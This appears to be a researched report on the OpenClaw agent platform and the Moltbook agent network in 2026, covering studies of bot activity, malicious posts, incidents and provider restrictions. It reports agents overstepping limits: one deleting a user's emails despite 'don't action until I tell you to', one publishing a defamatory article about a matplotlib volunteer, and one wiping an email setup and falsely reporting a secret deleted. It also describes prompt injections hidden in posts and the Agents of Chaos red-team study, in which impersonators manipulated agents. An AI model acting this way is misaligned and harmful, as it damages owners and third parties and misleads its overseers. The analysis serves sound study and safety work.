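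Wiz contacted Moltbook's maintainer at 21:48 UTC on 31 January and reported the fault 18 minutes later. The first fix, at 23:29, blocked access to the tables containing the keys and email addresses, and a second followed at 00:13 on 1 February. Wiz then found that it could still edit posts, and Moltbook blocked this at 00:44. The last fix came at 01:00, three hours and 12 minutes after first contact. The security researcher Jameson O'Reilly had independently found the same fault, and the news site 404 Media reported it on 31 January.

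### What 88 agents per owner means

Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but Wiz found only about 17,000 owners in the database, or 88 agents per owner. Wiz concluded that the network was largely people operating fleets of bots.

The average of 88 agents per owner may describe hardly any real owner, because nothing limited registrations and one person with a short script could have created a million agents that never did anything. Li found that only 55,932 agents had written anything in the first fortnight, less than 4% of the advertised number. In June, after Meta had bought the site, Moltbook listed nearly 2.9 million registered agents, of which people had verified about 7%.

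Zerhoudi and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion, that there were no bot farms. They examined 106,916 X accounts linked to agents and found that all but eight controlled exactly one agent. But a person can open many X accounts. They also found that 71% of these accounts had a default picture and no description, and that the typical account had no followers. Li found that 31% of the agents in the first part of the study shared a base name with at least two others, including 167 named coalition_node. So an active owner probably ran more than one agent on average, but fewer than the 88-to-1 ratio suggests.

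### Who wrote the viral posts?

In Moltbook's first days, posts about consciousness, a lobster religion and the end of humanity impressed people who knew the technology well. Elon Musk called the site "the very early stages of the singularity". Karpathy was just as enthusiastic at first, but soon called it "a dumpster fire" and warned people not to run the software on their computers. Willison called the posts "complete slop" and thought the agents were acting out science fiction from their training data, but he also took the posts as evidence that agents had recently become much more powerful. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said Moltbook might be a passing fad but OpenClaw was not.

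By then, Wiz had shown that any person could publish as an "agent" with a simple web request. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk research group, traced several widely shared screenshots to human marketing accounts or to posts that did not exist on the site. His findings show that people were behind some of the famous examples, but not how common this was.

Li tried to measure it from the timing of posts. If an agent posts only on its heartbeat, the gaps between its posts should be fairly even. An owner can also prompt a post at any time, which makes the gaps uneven. Li measured this unevenness with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean.

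Suppose an agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours. The mean is 4 hours. The differences from the mean are 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1, and their squares average 0.4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 0.63 hours, and dividing it by the mean gives a coefficient of about 0.16. Another agent leaves gaps of 0.2, 0.3, 12, 0.5 and 7 hours. The mean is again 4 hours, but the squared differences average 22.7, so the standard deviation is 4.8 hours and the coefficient is about 1.2.

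Li treats agents scoring below 0.5 as leaning autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced. Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents had the five posts needed for the calculation. Of these, 15.3% leaned autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between.

Li then found the first post on each of six viral themes and checked how regularly the account behind it posted. The accounts that started the consciousness, cryptocurrency and "Crustafarianism" (the lobster religion) themes posted irregularly. The account that posted the first anti-human manifesto fell in the middle group, with a coefficient of 0.88. Li couldn't classify the accounts that first mentioned a secret language or wrote about "my human". None of the six themes started with a clearly autonomous agent, and Li concludes that people were behind most of the viral posts.

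### How far the timing can be trusted

An agent can post irregularly without anyone prompting it. The table applies Li's formula to four invented agents that nobody prompts.

| What the agent does | Coefficient | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| posts every four hours for 14 days | 0 | autonomous |
| checks every four hours and posts at random one time in four | 0.87 | in between |
| posts every four hours for 14 days, apart from one 44-hour outage | 1.02 | human-influenced |
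| posts every four hours for 40 hours, then every half hour for 40 hours | 1.24 | human-influenced |

The second case matters because the checklist let agents decide whether to post. If an agent posts at random on a fraction p of its visits, its coefficient is √(1 − p), so it must post on more than three-quarters of them to count as autonomous. The other two cases resemble events in Li's data. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours at the start of February and shortened the heartbeat on 5 February. Li removed gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing the outage.

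Li's results suggest that this is a real problem. Between 7 and 10 February, when there was no outage, 39.3% of active agents had regular timing, compared with 15.3% over the whole fortnight. Li attributes the difference to agents that look regular for a few days but turn out to be irregular over a longer period. That may be true of some agents, but the outage would produce the same difference.

Other studies found irregular timing in agents that were plainly automated. Zerhoudi and colleagues examined the 100 most active agents still posting in March and classed 99 as irregular, using a slightly lower threshold and counting comments as well as posts. One of them had performed 58,995 actions, typically about a hundredth of a second apart, which no person could do by hand. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers ran their own agents on Moltbook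 every 20 minutes, but the timing was still uneven because they had to restart some sessions by hand after the agents hit usage limits.

Regular timing doesn't prove autonomy either. If an owner uses a personality file to instruct an agent to preach about consciousness and then leaves the agent alone, it will post at regular intervals, but the idea will have come from the owner.

Li had hoped to confirm the classification with other evidence, but timing had no significant association with promotional language or other signs of prompting in the posts, or with the type of X account that owned the agent. Li interprets this to mean that timing, content and account type reflect three separate aspects of human influence. It could equally mean that timing measures something other than human influence.

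That leaves the outage as the main check. Moltbook had reset every agent's key, so owners had to log their agents in again by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing. Li takes this as confirmation, on the grounds that agents with attentive owners came back first. But an agent with regular timing and an attentive owner would also have come back early. Agents that posted both before and after the outage also have a long gap in their record, which raises their coefficient and may account for part of the result. Elsewhere in the paper, Li says the opposite, that heartbeat-driven agents needed no reconfiguration and resumed before the human operators returned.

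The dates are uncertain too. Li writes in the methods section that the site went offline at 17:35 UTC on 31 January, which would make the outage almost 68 hours long. But *When Agents Talk*, by the AI security company 10a Labs (2026), records new posts at 20:53 that evening. An outage of 44 hours fits a start on 1 February, the date Li gives in the introduction. Li wrote the paper in under three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

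The finding about the viral themes is also weaker than it sounds. Li could classify the timing of only four of the six first authors. If 15.3% of agents are regular, four agents picked at random would include no regular agents about half the time. The searches for first authors also used broad keywords, and the post identified as the first about "consciousness" was about error correction in quantum computing and other fields.

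Li also notes that the themes became rarer after the restart, when owners had to make an effort to return. Anti-human posts fell the most, from 0.43% of posts to 0.06%. But Li attributes the phrase "my human" to Moltbook's instruction file, and posts using it also became about four times rarer, a bigger fall than for consciousness, cryptocurrency or the lobster religion. A fall after the restart therefore doesn't show whether a theme came from owners or from the platform.

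It is also easy to mistake an instruction for a custom, as with the phrase "my human." Holtz found it in about 9% of messages and thought it had emerged as a cultural norm on the site, but the instruction file included a suggestion that agents share something they had helped their human with that day.

People wrote or staged some of the viral posts, and owners and the platform influenced many more, but nobody has reliable figures. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) covers 61 days of activity and concludes that its data can't show whether an agent was autonomous, directed by a person or operated by one. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) reached the same conclusion in November, so ten months of research have not solved the problem. A better test would need a group of agents whose owners had recorded every prompt they gave.

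### Plenty of comments, hardly any conversation

The network studies don't depend on knowing who wrote each post, and they largely agree. Holtz studied the first three and a half days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments. Posts that received comments typically got the first within 24 seconds, but 93.5% of comments received no reply. More than a third of messages were exact copies of others, and seven templates accounted for 16% of everything written. Holtz, too, could not verify that autonomous agents wrote the messages.

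Reciprocity is the share of links between agents in which each has replied to the other. Holtz measured 19.7%, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3% over 40 days, and Li found 1.1% over two weeks. All three figures are low, but they aren't directly comparable. Li, for example, counted only comments on posts and had complete comment threads for a minority of posts. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) compares Moltbook with Reddit and also finds that exchanges on Moltbook are mostly one-way and resemble broadcasting.

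Communities didn't keep to their subjects. Zerhoudi and colleagues report that the chess community discussed other topics but not chess. One general community held 63% of all posts, and almost two thirds of those were automated messages for creating cryptocurrency tokens.

Hostile posts got attention but didn't seem to make the whole site more hostile. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026) analysed almost 2.9 million posts. Negative posts drew many more replies than others, but most of the replies were neutral, and there was little sign of negativity spreading from one day to the next. These findings don't fit the early impression that agents were talking each other into hating humanity.

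The lack of conversation meant that agents did almost nothing to filter what other agents would read. On Reddit, users vote down spam and bad advice, which makes it less visible. Zerhoudi and colleagues found downvotes on only 1,084 of 6.7 million Moltbook comments.

### Malicious posts

10a Labs used a language model to classify 228,684 posts from 28 January to 13 February and labelled 18.28% of them harmful. Most of these (12.88% of all posts) were "manipulative", a category that included anti-human talk and fear appeals and that the researchers say may be too broad. Another 3.7% were toxic, meaning insults and harassment, and 1.48%, or 3,378 posts, were malicious, meaning scams, theft or attacks. A security expert reviewed the malicious posts by hand.

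Some malicious posts offered a new skill from an untrusted server, and others gave a "simple" way to join a project that would run unknown code on the owner's computer. One offered free access to Claude Opus 4.5 through an outside service, which could then have read everything the agent sent to the model. In another, the poster asked other agents for their API keys while complaining that its own owner shared keys all the time. Many of the malicious posts appeared in ordinary discussions of tools and automation, where an agent looking for help was likely to find them.

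A few accounts produced a large share of the abuse. On 31 January, two accounts that 10a Labs attributes to one operator published 7,179 spam posts, including 4,999 in a single minute. If the study counted all of them as harmful, they made up about a sixth of its harmful posts. In 1,884 of the spam posts, the operator hid fake system instructions telling other agents to upvote and follow.

In a smaller sample, the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway found prompt injections in 2.6% of content, according to Li. An agent that returns every half hour would encounter many of them at that rate, but the figure doesn't measure how many attacks succeed. A model may ignore the injected instruction, or the agent may lack the tool needed to carry it out. 10a Labs did not measure whether any agent obeyed, and nobody seems to have linked malicious Moltbook posts to damage on owners' computers.

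Malicious instructions can in principle pass from agent to agent. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a controlled email experiment in which this happened, but it does not describe an uncontrolled outbreak on public email systems.

Agents also leaked secrets in public posts, where Zerhoudi and colleagues found API keys and login tokens. These leaks were separate from the open database, so repairing it could not have prevented them.

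### Attempts at repair

Moltbook's first rate limit, listed in the instruction file from 31 January, allowed each account 100 comments a day. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no effect on the site as a whole. Li found that four accounts wrote over 118,000 comments on 5 February, almost 300 times their combined limit. Either Moltbook's server did not enforce the limit that day or the operators found a way round it. The accounts almost stopped commenting afterwards, which Li attributes to intervention by the platform.

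From 8 February, new agents were limited to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours. The average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to four, almost entirely because new agents commented less. The average number of posts hardly changed, at 3.57, so some new agents must have exceeded the limit of three.

Moltbook had to reset every key after the breach because anyone might have copied the old ones. The reset also showed which owners were still paying attention, and many early agents never returned. The share of promotional posts rose from 20% to 28%, presumably because people with something to sell had the most reason to log in again. The reset made stolen keys useless, but it couldn't stop owners from posting by hand through their agents' accounts.

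Moltbook then tried to keep people out with a reverse CAPTCHA. An ordinary CAPTCHA is a puzzle that is easier for people than for programs. Moltbook's was a maths problem in deliberately garbled text, which a language model can read much faster than a person. 10a Labs points out that a person can give the puzzle to a model and post whatever they like.

10a Labs dates the puzzle to early February, while Zerhoudi and colleagues found it in the instruction file from 25 February. The earlier date is probably right for the puzzle itself, because many posts already had "verified" status before 25 February.

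Zerhoudi and colleagues consider the puzzle a failure. In the week after 25 February, daily posts rose from 12,176 to 31,629, and the share flagged as spam nearly doubled to 15.6%. Moltbook also relaxed its advice on following other agents that day, so the increase can't be attributed to the puzzle alone. The puzzle may even have helped. The share of posts that passed verification fell from 60.3% to 27.6%, so the number of verified posts rose only from about 7,300 a day to 8,700. Most of the additional posts had therefore not passed. Moltbook was supposed to hide such posts from the public, and if it did, readers saw much less of the extra spam than the totals suggest.

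*Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) explores a more general way to check that a visitor is an agent, combining challenges with passive analysis of the visitor's normal behavior. Someone can still use a model to pass a challenge and then switch to a script, so a site must decide how often to repeat the test and how much a visitor may do after passing it. Frequent tests make abuse harder but slow down legitimate agents.

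Even a perfect test would show only that a model was involved, not whether the owner had dictated the post. To stop someone who floods the site or publishes malicious skills, Moltbook would need to know which person is responsible for an agent, and a claim from an X account with no followers and no picture is very weak evidence of that.

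## What agents did when people put them to use

An agent can do harm by carrying out its owner's task badly, even when no thief or malware is involved. The three best-known cases date from February 2026, a few weeks after OpenClaw became famous.

### A deleted inbox

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. OpenClaw had handled her low-stakes test inbox for weeks without trouble before she connected it to her main one. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she asked what it would archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. On 23 February she wrote on X that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

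The likely cause is compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports that the failure happened during the compaction of a large inbox. If the summary left out the instruction to wait, the model no longer had it. The test inbox was presumably too small to trigger compaction, which would explain the weeks without trouble.

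The press reports are based on Yue's own posts but disagree about the damage. TechBriefly reports more than 200 deleted emails. LatestLY reports the loss of the entire inbox in its headline but hundreds of emails "deleted and archived" in its article, and archived mail is easy to recover. The basic account is credible because Yue had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed her professionally. According to International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, the agent apologised and promised that it wouldn't happen again, though that promise offers little protection if the next compaction can remove it too.

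### A dating profile nobody ordered

Jack Luo, a 21-year-old computer science student in California, told his OpenClaw agent to join Moltbook and other platforms to see what it could do. The agent created a profile for him on MoltMatch, a dating site where agents choose matches for their owners, and began screening candidates. Luo was looking for love, but he hadn't asked for the profile. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), a story from the news agency AFP, quotes him as saying that it "doesn't really show who I actually am".

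Luo's case is milder than Yue's. His agent didn't break a prohibition, and a dating site is arguably one of the "other platforms". AFP paraphrases his instruction, so it is hard to judge how far the agent went beyond it.

AFP also found that one of the site's most popular profiles used photos of June Chong, a Malaysian model who had no agent and had never agreed to their use. OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Creates Unauthorized Dating Profiles, Raising Privacy Concerns* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, attributes the fake profile to OpenClaw. But Andy Chun, a professor at Hong Kong Polytechnic University, told AFP that a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account with Chong's photos, which would make this ordinary impersonation by a human.

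### An attack on a volunteer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project accepts new code only if a person involved can show that they understand it. In February, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a small performance improvement, and Shambaugh closed the request.

Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces the opening of Shambaugh's account. He writes that the agent researched him online and published an article accusing him of prejudice, ego and fear of competition, based partly on invented details. Willison (2026) also described the closed request and the agent's reply, which linked to the article. There is therefore no serious doubt that the article existed, but it is still unclear whether a person ordered it.

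The agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", The Decoder reports. Shambaugh quoted the operator's statement in a later post, which the AI Incident Database reproduces (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, 2026). The agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it before publication. But when the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

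The operator also published the agent's personality file, which described the agent as a programming god and included instructions not to stand down or let people intimidate it. However, the file's "only real rule" began "Don't be an asshole". The file contained no instructions to act maliciously and no text meant to stop the model from refusing requests. OpenClaw's default version of the file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when two of the combative lines had appeared, so the agent may have written some of them.

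Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote the article while posing as an agent. The code request, the attack and a later apology all came within one 59-hour stretch of activity, and the agent posted articles of about 1,000 words faster than a person could have researched and written them. This is good evidence against a human author, but much weaker evidence against an operator who typed one line asking for the article. On that point, Shambaugh has to rely mainly on the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive, and no outsider has seen the agent's full logs.

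404 Media reports that the technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about the case because it contained quotes fabricated by AI.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week test in February in which twenty AI researchers tried to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. The team, led from Northeastern University, gave each agent its own virtual machine, an email account, memory files and access to a Discord server. The agents could run any command and use any tool. Four of them (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on Kimi K2.5, and the other two (Doug and Mira) ran on Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers used conversation, email and shared documents, but no malware. The paper contains eleven case studies, one of them a success for the agents, and five more attempts that the agents resisted.

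Most of the failures involved people who had no authority over the agent. Doug and Mira listed and moved files for a researcher who wasn't their owner. Ash gave another researcher a list of 124 emails and then the contents of nine. Jarvis refused a researcher's request for a Social Security number in an email, but handed over the whole email, including the number, when asked for that instead.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. In the shared channel, Ash noticed that the permanent user ID was different and refused to cooperate. In a new private channel, it accepted the false name and deleted its own memory and configuration files on request. After the two weeks, the same trick got Ash to send a defamatory message about an invented person to its whole mailing list.

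Another researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and added "holidays" on which agents had to behave in certain ways. Ash then tried to get other agents to shut down, removed people from the server and, without prompting, passed the link to Jarvis.

Some failures were far out of proportion to the request. A researcher told Ash a secret by email and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it suggested resetting the account, asked for confirmation and wiped the local email setup, which its owner had to reinstall by hand. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email company still had the message. Ash had also named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them kept rejecting its apologies as inadequate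 until Ash had removed names from its memory and agreed to leave the server. Ash's owner reversed the agreement to leave by sending one message.

Other tests wasted resources. About ten emails with large attachments overwhelmed the mail server that Doug and Mira's owner ran. Ash and Flux, told to reply to each other, did so for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, the small chunks of text that model providers charge for. The tokens cost very little. The background jobs the agents also started were a larger problem, because they had no end point and would run until somebody noticed them.

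Quinn's answers about Jimmy Lai, the imprisoned Hong Kong publisher, broke off with an "unknown error" that the agent's owner couldn't have fixed. Shapira and colleagues attribute the error to the Chinese company that provides Kimi.

The agents also behaved well in several tests. One refused to pass hidden instructions to other agents, whether the researcher encoded them, put them in an image or presented them as system settings. An agent refused to forge an email sender's address. Jarvis, which had leaked the bank details, would not alter the stored emails, though it was technically able to. Doug noticed a suspicious pattern in one researcher's requests and warned Mira, and the two agreed on a stricter policy. Doug also taught Mira to download research papers on a machine with a different setup.

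The agents Doug and Mira rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's Discord account. This success was weaker than it looked, because they checked the claim by asking that same account, which the impostor would have controlled if the claim were true.

The setup was more permissive than a careful owner would choose. OpenClaw's developers would also have expected some of these results in a shared chat, given their trust model, but the results still matter because owners do put agents in group chats. Ash appears in seven of the eleven case studies, but the researchers didn't run the same tests on every agent, so it is impossible to tell whether this was because of the model, Ash's configuration or how much attention it received.

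### What went wrong, and whether a test would have shown it

| Cause | Main examples | Would a test before release have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction lost or misread | Yue's inbox | yes, with a mailbox of realistic size |
| Wrong person obeyed | Ash and the false display name, Jarvis and the private email | probably, with outside testers |
| Scope exceeded | Luo's profile, the matplotlib article, Ash's email reset | only in part |
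| No way to stop the agent remotely | Yue's inbox | yes, easily |

Yue had in effect tested the agent herself, but the result misled her because the test inbox was too small. A reviewer could fill a dummy mailbox with thousands of messages, tell the agent to wait, and then check whether anything disappears. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenClaw prompts the agent to save important information before compaction, but the model still selects what to save. A confirmation prompt enforced by the harness doesn't depend on whether the instruction stays in the model's context.

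A remote stop is even easier to test, since the reviewer only has to start a long task and try to halt it from a phone. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2023 list by Shavit and others of seven practices for safe deployment, which already included the ability to shut an agent down mid-task.

Outside testers would very likely have found some cases of agents obeying the wrong person, since twenty researchers found many in two weeks using little more than conversation. A short review could still have missed the display-name trick, because several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one succeeded. Putting the owner's permanent user ID in the agent's instructions would partly fix this on Discord, but other services may not have an equivalent.

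Developers can't always fix the failures found in a review. Shapira and colleagues separate flaws that better engineering could remove from those, such as vulnerability to prompt injection, that are built into how current models work. If developers can't remove a flaw, they can only tighten limits on access or decide not to release the system.

Failures of scope are the hardest to anticipate. MoltMatch didn't exist when Steinberger published his code, although a tester could have given the agent a vague order and watched which accounts it opened. The matplotlib article depended on an altered personality file, an operator who didn't want the agent to ask questions, and a rejection, so a test of the default settings would probably have missed it.

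Shapira and colleagues explain such cases with a 0-to-5 scale of autonomy. At level 3, an agent recognises when a task is beyond it and hands control back to a person. They argue that OpenClaw agents take actions suited to level 4 with a level 2 understanding. If that is right, testers should measure how reliably an agent stops to ask, as well as whether it completes tasks.

### Who is to blame

David Krueger of the University of Montreal told AFP that it can be unclear whether an agent misbehaved because of its design or because its user told it to. Shapira and colleagues consider whether responsibility for Ash's email reset lies with the researcher who asked for it, the agent, the owner who set no access controls, the developers of the harness or the model provider, but they don't choose between them.

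The case for blaming the user is strongest in the matplotlib incident, because the operator discouraged the agent from asking and left it running after the harm was public. It is much weaker for Yue, who had tried the agent on a less important inbox and clearly told it to wait. OpenClaw's developers could answer that they warn owners in the documentation not to rely on the model to obey, and that owners choose what access to give. But someone who types "wait" will reasonably expect the program to wait, and only the developers could build a stop button that works from a phone.

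Owners have had to work out many precautions among themselves. Akhond and colleagues collected 543 suggestions from Reddit comments on security problems, including giving agents fewer permissions, isolating them, monitoring them and requiring human approval. Most of this useful advice reaches people only after something has gone wrong.

Model providers have some responsibility too. Shambaugh stresses that a file in plain English was enough to produce the article attacking him, and a provider could train its model to refuse to write such an article. Shapira and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and to respond to distress made Ash easier to pressure. But a provider can't easily supervise an agent. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent did.

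Blame therefore depends on the cause. Developers are best placed to prevent agents from losing instructions or failing to stop, owners can supervise what their agents publish, and model providers can influence what the model will write. Legal liability may be divided differently.

### The missing incident rate

Nobody has counted incidents per user, so the cases show that these failures can happen, and sometimes why, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to establish that vulnerabilities exist, not to estimate failure rates. They didn't record every unsuccessful attack, so their ten failures and five successful defences don't imply a failure rate of two in three.

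News coverage is no better as a measure. The University of Hong Kong estimated in early February that OpenClaw had 300,000 to 400,000 users. If one in 100 of them had lost emails as Yue did, there would have been 3,000 to 4,000 victims, compared with three or four if the rate was one in 100,000. Press coverage might have been much the same at either rate, since Yue's case made the news because of her job. Fortune (2026) describes her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

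The Reddit reports that Akhond and colleagues collected don't give a rate either, because some owners post often and most owners probably never post. Calculating a rate would require a known group of owners who recorded both what they asked their agents to do and what went wrong.

### What owners get in return

The evidence of benefit is also mostly anecdotal. AFP found many users delighted that the program could send emails and buy things for them, and others who described a chaotic experience. Small businesses and freelancers use OpenClaw to research sales prospects and audit websites. Even Yue's agent had handled the test inbox well enough that she trusted it with her real one.

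Shapira and colleagues saw agents solve some difficult problems without help. One set up an entire email service over several hours by comparing providers and correcting its own mistakes. Such successes were unusual. The agents often got stuck during setup, their scheduled tasks frequently failed to run, and they generally asked for detailed instructions even when the researchers had told them to act independently. Some of these problems came from bugs that a later version fixed.

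Weekly downloads later reached a record, which is the best indirect evidence that people found the agents useful, because people rarely keep installing software that does nothing for them. Nobody seems to have measured how much time owners save after subtracting the hours they spend on setup, supervision and repairs.

Such a measurement would still leave out the burden on other people. Shambaugh writes that matplotlib and many other open-source projects are struggling with a surge of low-quality contributions from coding agents. An agent's owner can produce a proposed change with one short message, but a volunteer then has to read the change.

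## What the companies around a project can do to limit it

An OpenClaw owner depends on other companies at almost every step. GitHub hosts the code, a model provider answers the agent's requests, a cloud company may run the gateway, a chat app relays the owner's instructions, and an employer may own the laptop or the mailbox. Any of them could have restricted the program in 2026 without Steinberger's consent. Anthropic and Google restricted it the most, and both gave reasons unrelated to safety.

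### What a model provider can see and stop

At each step, the harness sends the model provider the owner's request, the results of earlier actions and often the text of private mail. The provider could therefore notice a theft in progress, refuse a request or suspend the account behind it. It can't see actions that a skill's script takes without calling the model, and it can't remove the harness from anyone's computer.

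It may also have trouble recognising OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *Local models* says that OpenClaw leaves the hidden labels that identify the program out of requests to a custom proxy address. OpenClaw's *Anthropic* says that requests made with a type of Claude subscription token carry a Claude Code version number, which Anthropic uses to decide who gets its newer models. If Anthropic rejects the number as too old, OpenClaw takes the required version from the rejection and tries again.

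Anthropic's first move was to send Steinberger a cease-and-desist letter over the name "Clawd", according to The Indian Express' *‘First they copy…’ OpenClaw creator hits back at Anthropic policy* (2026), and the project became Moltbot on 27 January. A trademark covers only a product's name, so the letter did not change the code or what the agent could do. The rename also gave scammers some abandoned accounts to seize and made exposed copies harder to count.

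### The fight over subscriptions

The later restrictions were about price. A consumer subscription costs a flat monthly fee, while API developers pay for every token. Owners found they could log OpenClaw in with a subscription and run it all day for the flat fee.

| Date in 2026 | Company | What changed for subscribers |
|---|---|---|
| by mid-February | Anthropic | blocks outside tools, then forbids subscription logins in them |
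| 23 February | Google | defends cutting OpenClaw users off from its Antigravity service |
| 4 April | Anthropic | stops covering OpenClaw under flat-rate plans |
| May | Anthropic | reportedly allows some use again and announces a separate credit |
| 15 June | Anthropic | pauses the credit, and use still counts towards the plan's limits |
| 7 October | Anthropic | adds monthly API credits to some plans |

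Anthropic's first block was a change on its servers that suddenly disabled OpenClaw and several outside coding tools, according to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (2026). In February Anthropic added the rule to its consumer terms, which Tech Digest says explicitly banned using login tokens from Free, Pro and Max accounts in third-party tools.

Google acted next. Its engineer Varun Mohan wrote that "malicious usage" of Antigravity, Google's platform for vibe coding, had badly degraded the service for other customers. He seems to have meant heavy use through outside tools, since he added that some of the people affected hadn't known they were breaking the terms. VentureBeat noted that Google did not present this as a security issue.

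Some of those affected were paying $250 a month. PiunikaWeb (2026) reports that they saw a warning that their Google account had been disabled, but Google DeepMind said it had cut off only their access to Antigravity. One customer wrote in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a post on Google's developer forum, that after three weeks Google had refused to restore access, and that it was time to move to Codex or Claude Code. Google later promised clear steps for getting an account back but kept the ban. Steinberger called the restrictions "draconian", said he would drop support for Antigravity, and praised Anthropic as more collaborative.

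On 3 April, Boris Cherny, Anthropic's head of Claude Code, announced that Claude subscriptions would stop covering OpenClaw at noon Pacific time the next day. OpenClaw users could still use Claude with an API key or by buying extra usage. In an email to customers, quoted in TechRadar's *Bad news Claude users* (2026), Anthropic blamed an "outsized strain on our systems". It offered a one-time credit worth a month's subscription, discounts of up to 30% on prepaid usage, and refunds.

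Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open source. He and Dave Morin, an investor on OpenClaw's board, had tried to talk the company out of the cutoff and got it delayed by a week. Steinberger later complained of about 24 hours' notice, which seems to leave out that week. Cherny attributed the decision to "engineering constraints". The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that he had also written improvements to OpenClaw that made it cheaper to run on the API.

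### Capacity or competition?

It is reasonable to suspect a commercial motive. By April, Steinberger worked for OpenAI, and Anthropic had just enabled Claude to find and send files from a user's computer on instructions from a phone. But the first block seems to have come before OpenAI hired him, so the hire can't explain the whole policy.

The cost of running agents also makes the capacity argument plausible. The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) claims, without naming a source, that one busy agent could use $1,000 to $5,000 of API access in a day. It lists a price of $15 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6, so $1,000 buys about 67 million tokens. If the harness sends 100,000 tokens at each step, that is 670 steps a day, or one about every two minutes. A coding agent might run that often, but most home assistants surely don't.

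A much less active agent would still have been a bad deal for Anthropic. An agent that takes one step every half hour, at 100,000 tokens a step, would use $72 of input a day, or about $2,160 a month, nearly eleven times the price of the $200 Max plan. At 20,000 tokens a step, it would use $432 a month, still more than twice the price. Providers can process repeated text more cheaply, so their real costs would be lower, but a flat fee set for people who type their own questions clearly didn't cover this use.

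The Next Web also says that more than 135,000 instances were running at the time. SecurityScorecard had given the same number in February for copies exposed to the internet, and The Next Web's figure may well be that count described differently. If so, the total number running was higher, though not every copy used Claude.

### How the ban softened

The April rule soon changed. In May, OpenClaw's *OAuth* said Anthropic staff had told OpenClaw that owners could again use a subscription through Claude Code's command-line program. In mid-May, Anthropic announced that subscribers would get a separate monthly credit for outside agents, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Many customers took this as a cut, and some said they were switching to OpenAI's Codex. The credit was due to start on 15 June, but Anthropic suspended it two hours after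 announcing the start, according to 凤凰网科技.

Anthropic's current rules are hard for an owner to interpret. Its *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* says that third-party apps still draw on a subscriber's normal limits. But its *Legal and compliance* forbids outside developers to offer a Claude.ai login in their apps or to send requests through their users' plans, and the company may enforce this without notice. Anthropic does let people sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code, which OpenClaw can then operate for them. OpenClaw can also save a subscription token and use it directly, but this seems to conflict with a rule that developers may not collect or store such credentials, so owners who do it are relying on Anthropic to tolerate it.

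Throughout these changes, anyone who paid the API price could still run the same agent with the same mailbox access. A higher price presumably led some owners to run their agents less, which would have reduced the risk a little by accident. None of the measures distinguished between an agent in a sandbox and one with full control of a computer.

### Moving to another model

An owner who loses access to one provider can choose another in OpenClaw's settings and keep the agent's memory, skills and logins. OpenAI explicitly allows customers to use their ChatGPT subscriptions with OpenClaw, and OpenClaw's documentation also lists plans from Qwen, MiniMax and Z.AI. In May, while Anthropic was adding limits, OpenAI was offering new business customers two free months of Codex.

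Owners can prepare for a cut-off by listing several models in order of preference. If a provider returns an error, OpenClaw tries the next model for that turn. The documentation doesn't specify whether this covers every kind of suspension, but an agent could plausibly lose its main model mid-task and finish on another.

The last resort is an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. When it runs on the owner's own computer, no provider sees the requests or can stop them. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) reports that some owners looked into using such models after the April change. OpenClaw can now install a local model and test that it works with tools before making it the default. The smallest option needs at least 8 GiB of memory, which an ordinary laptop has, but the documentation warns that a model may answer short questions well and still fail at an agent's work.

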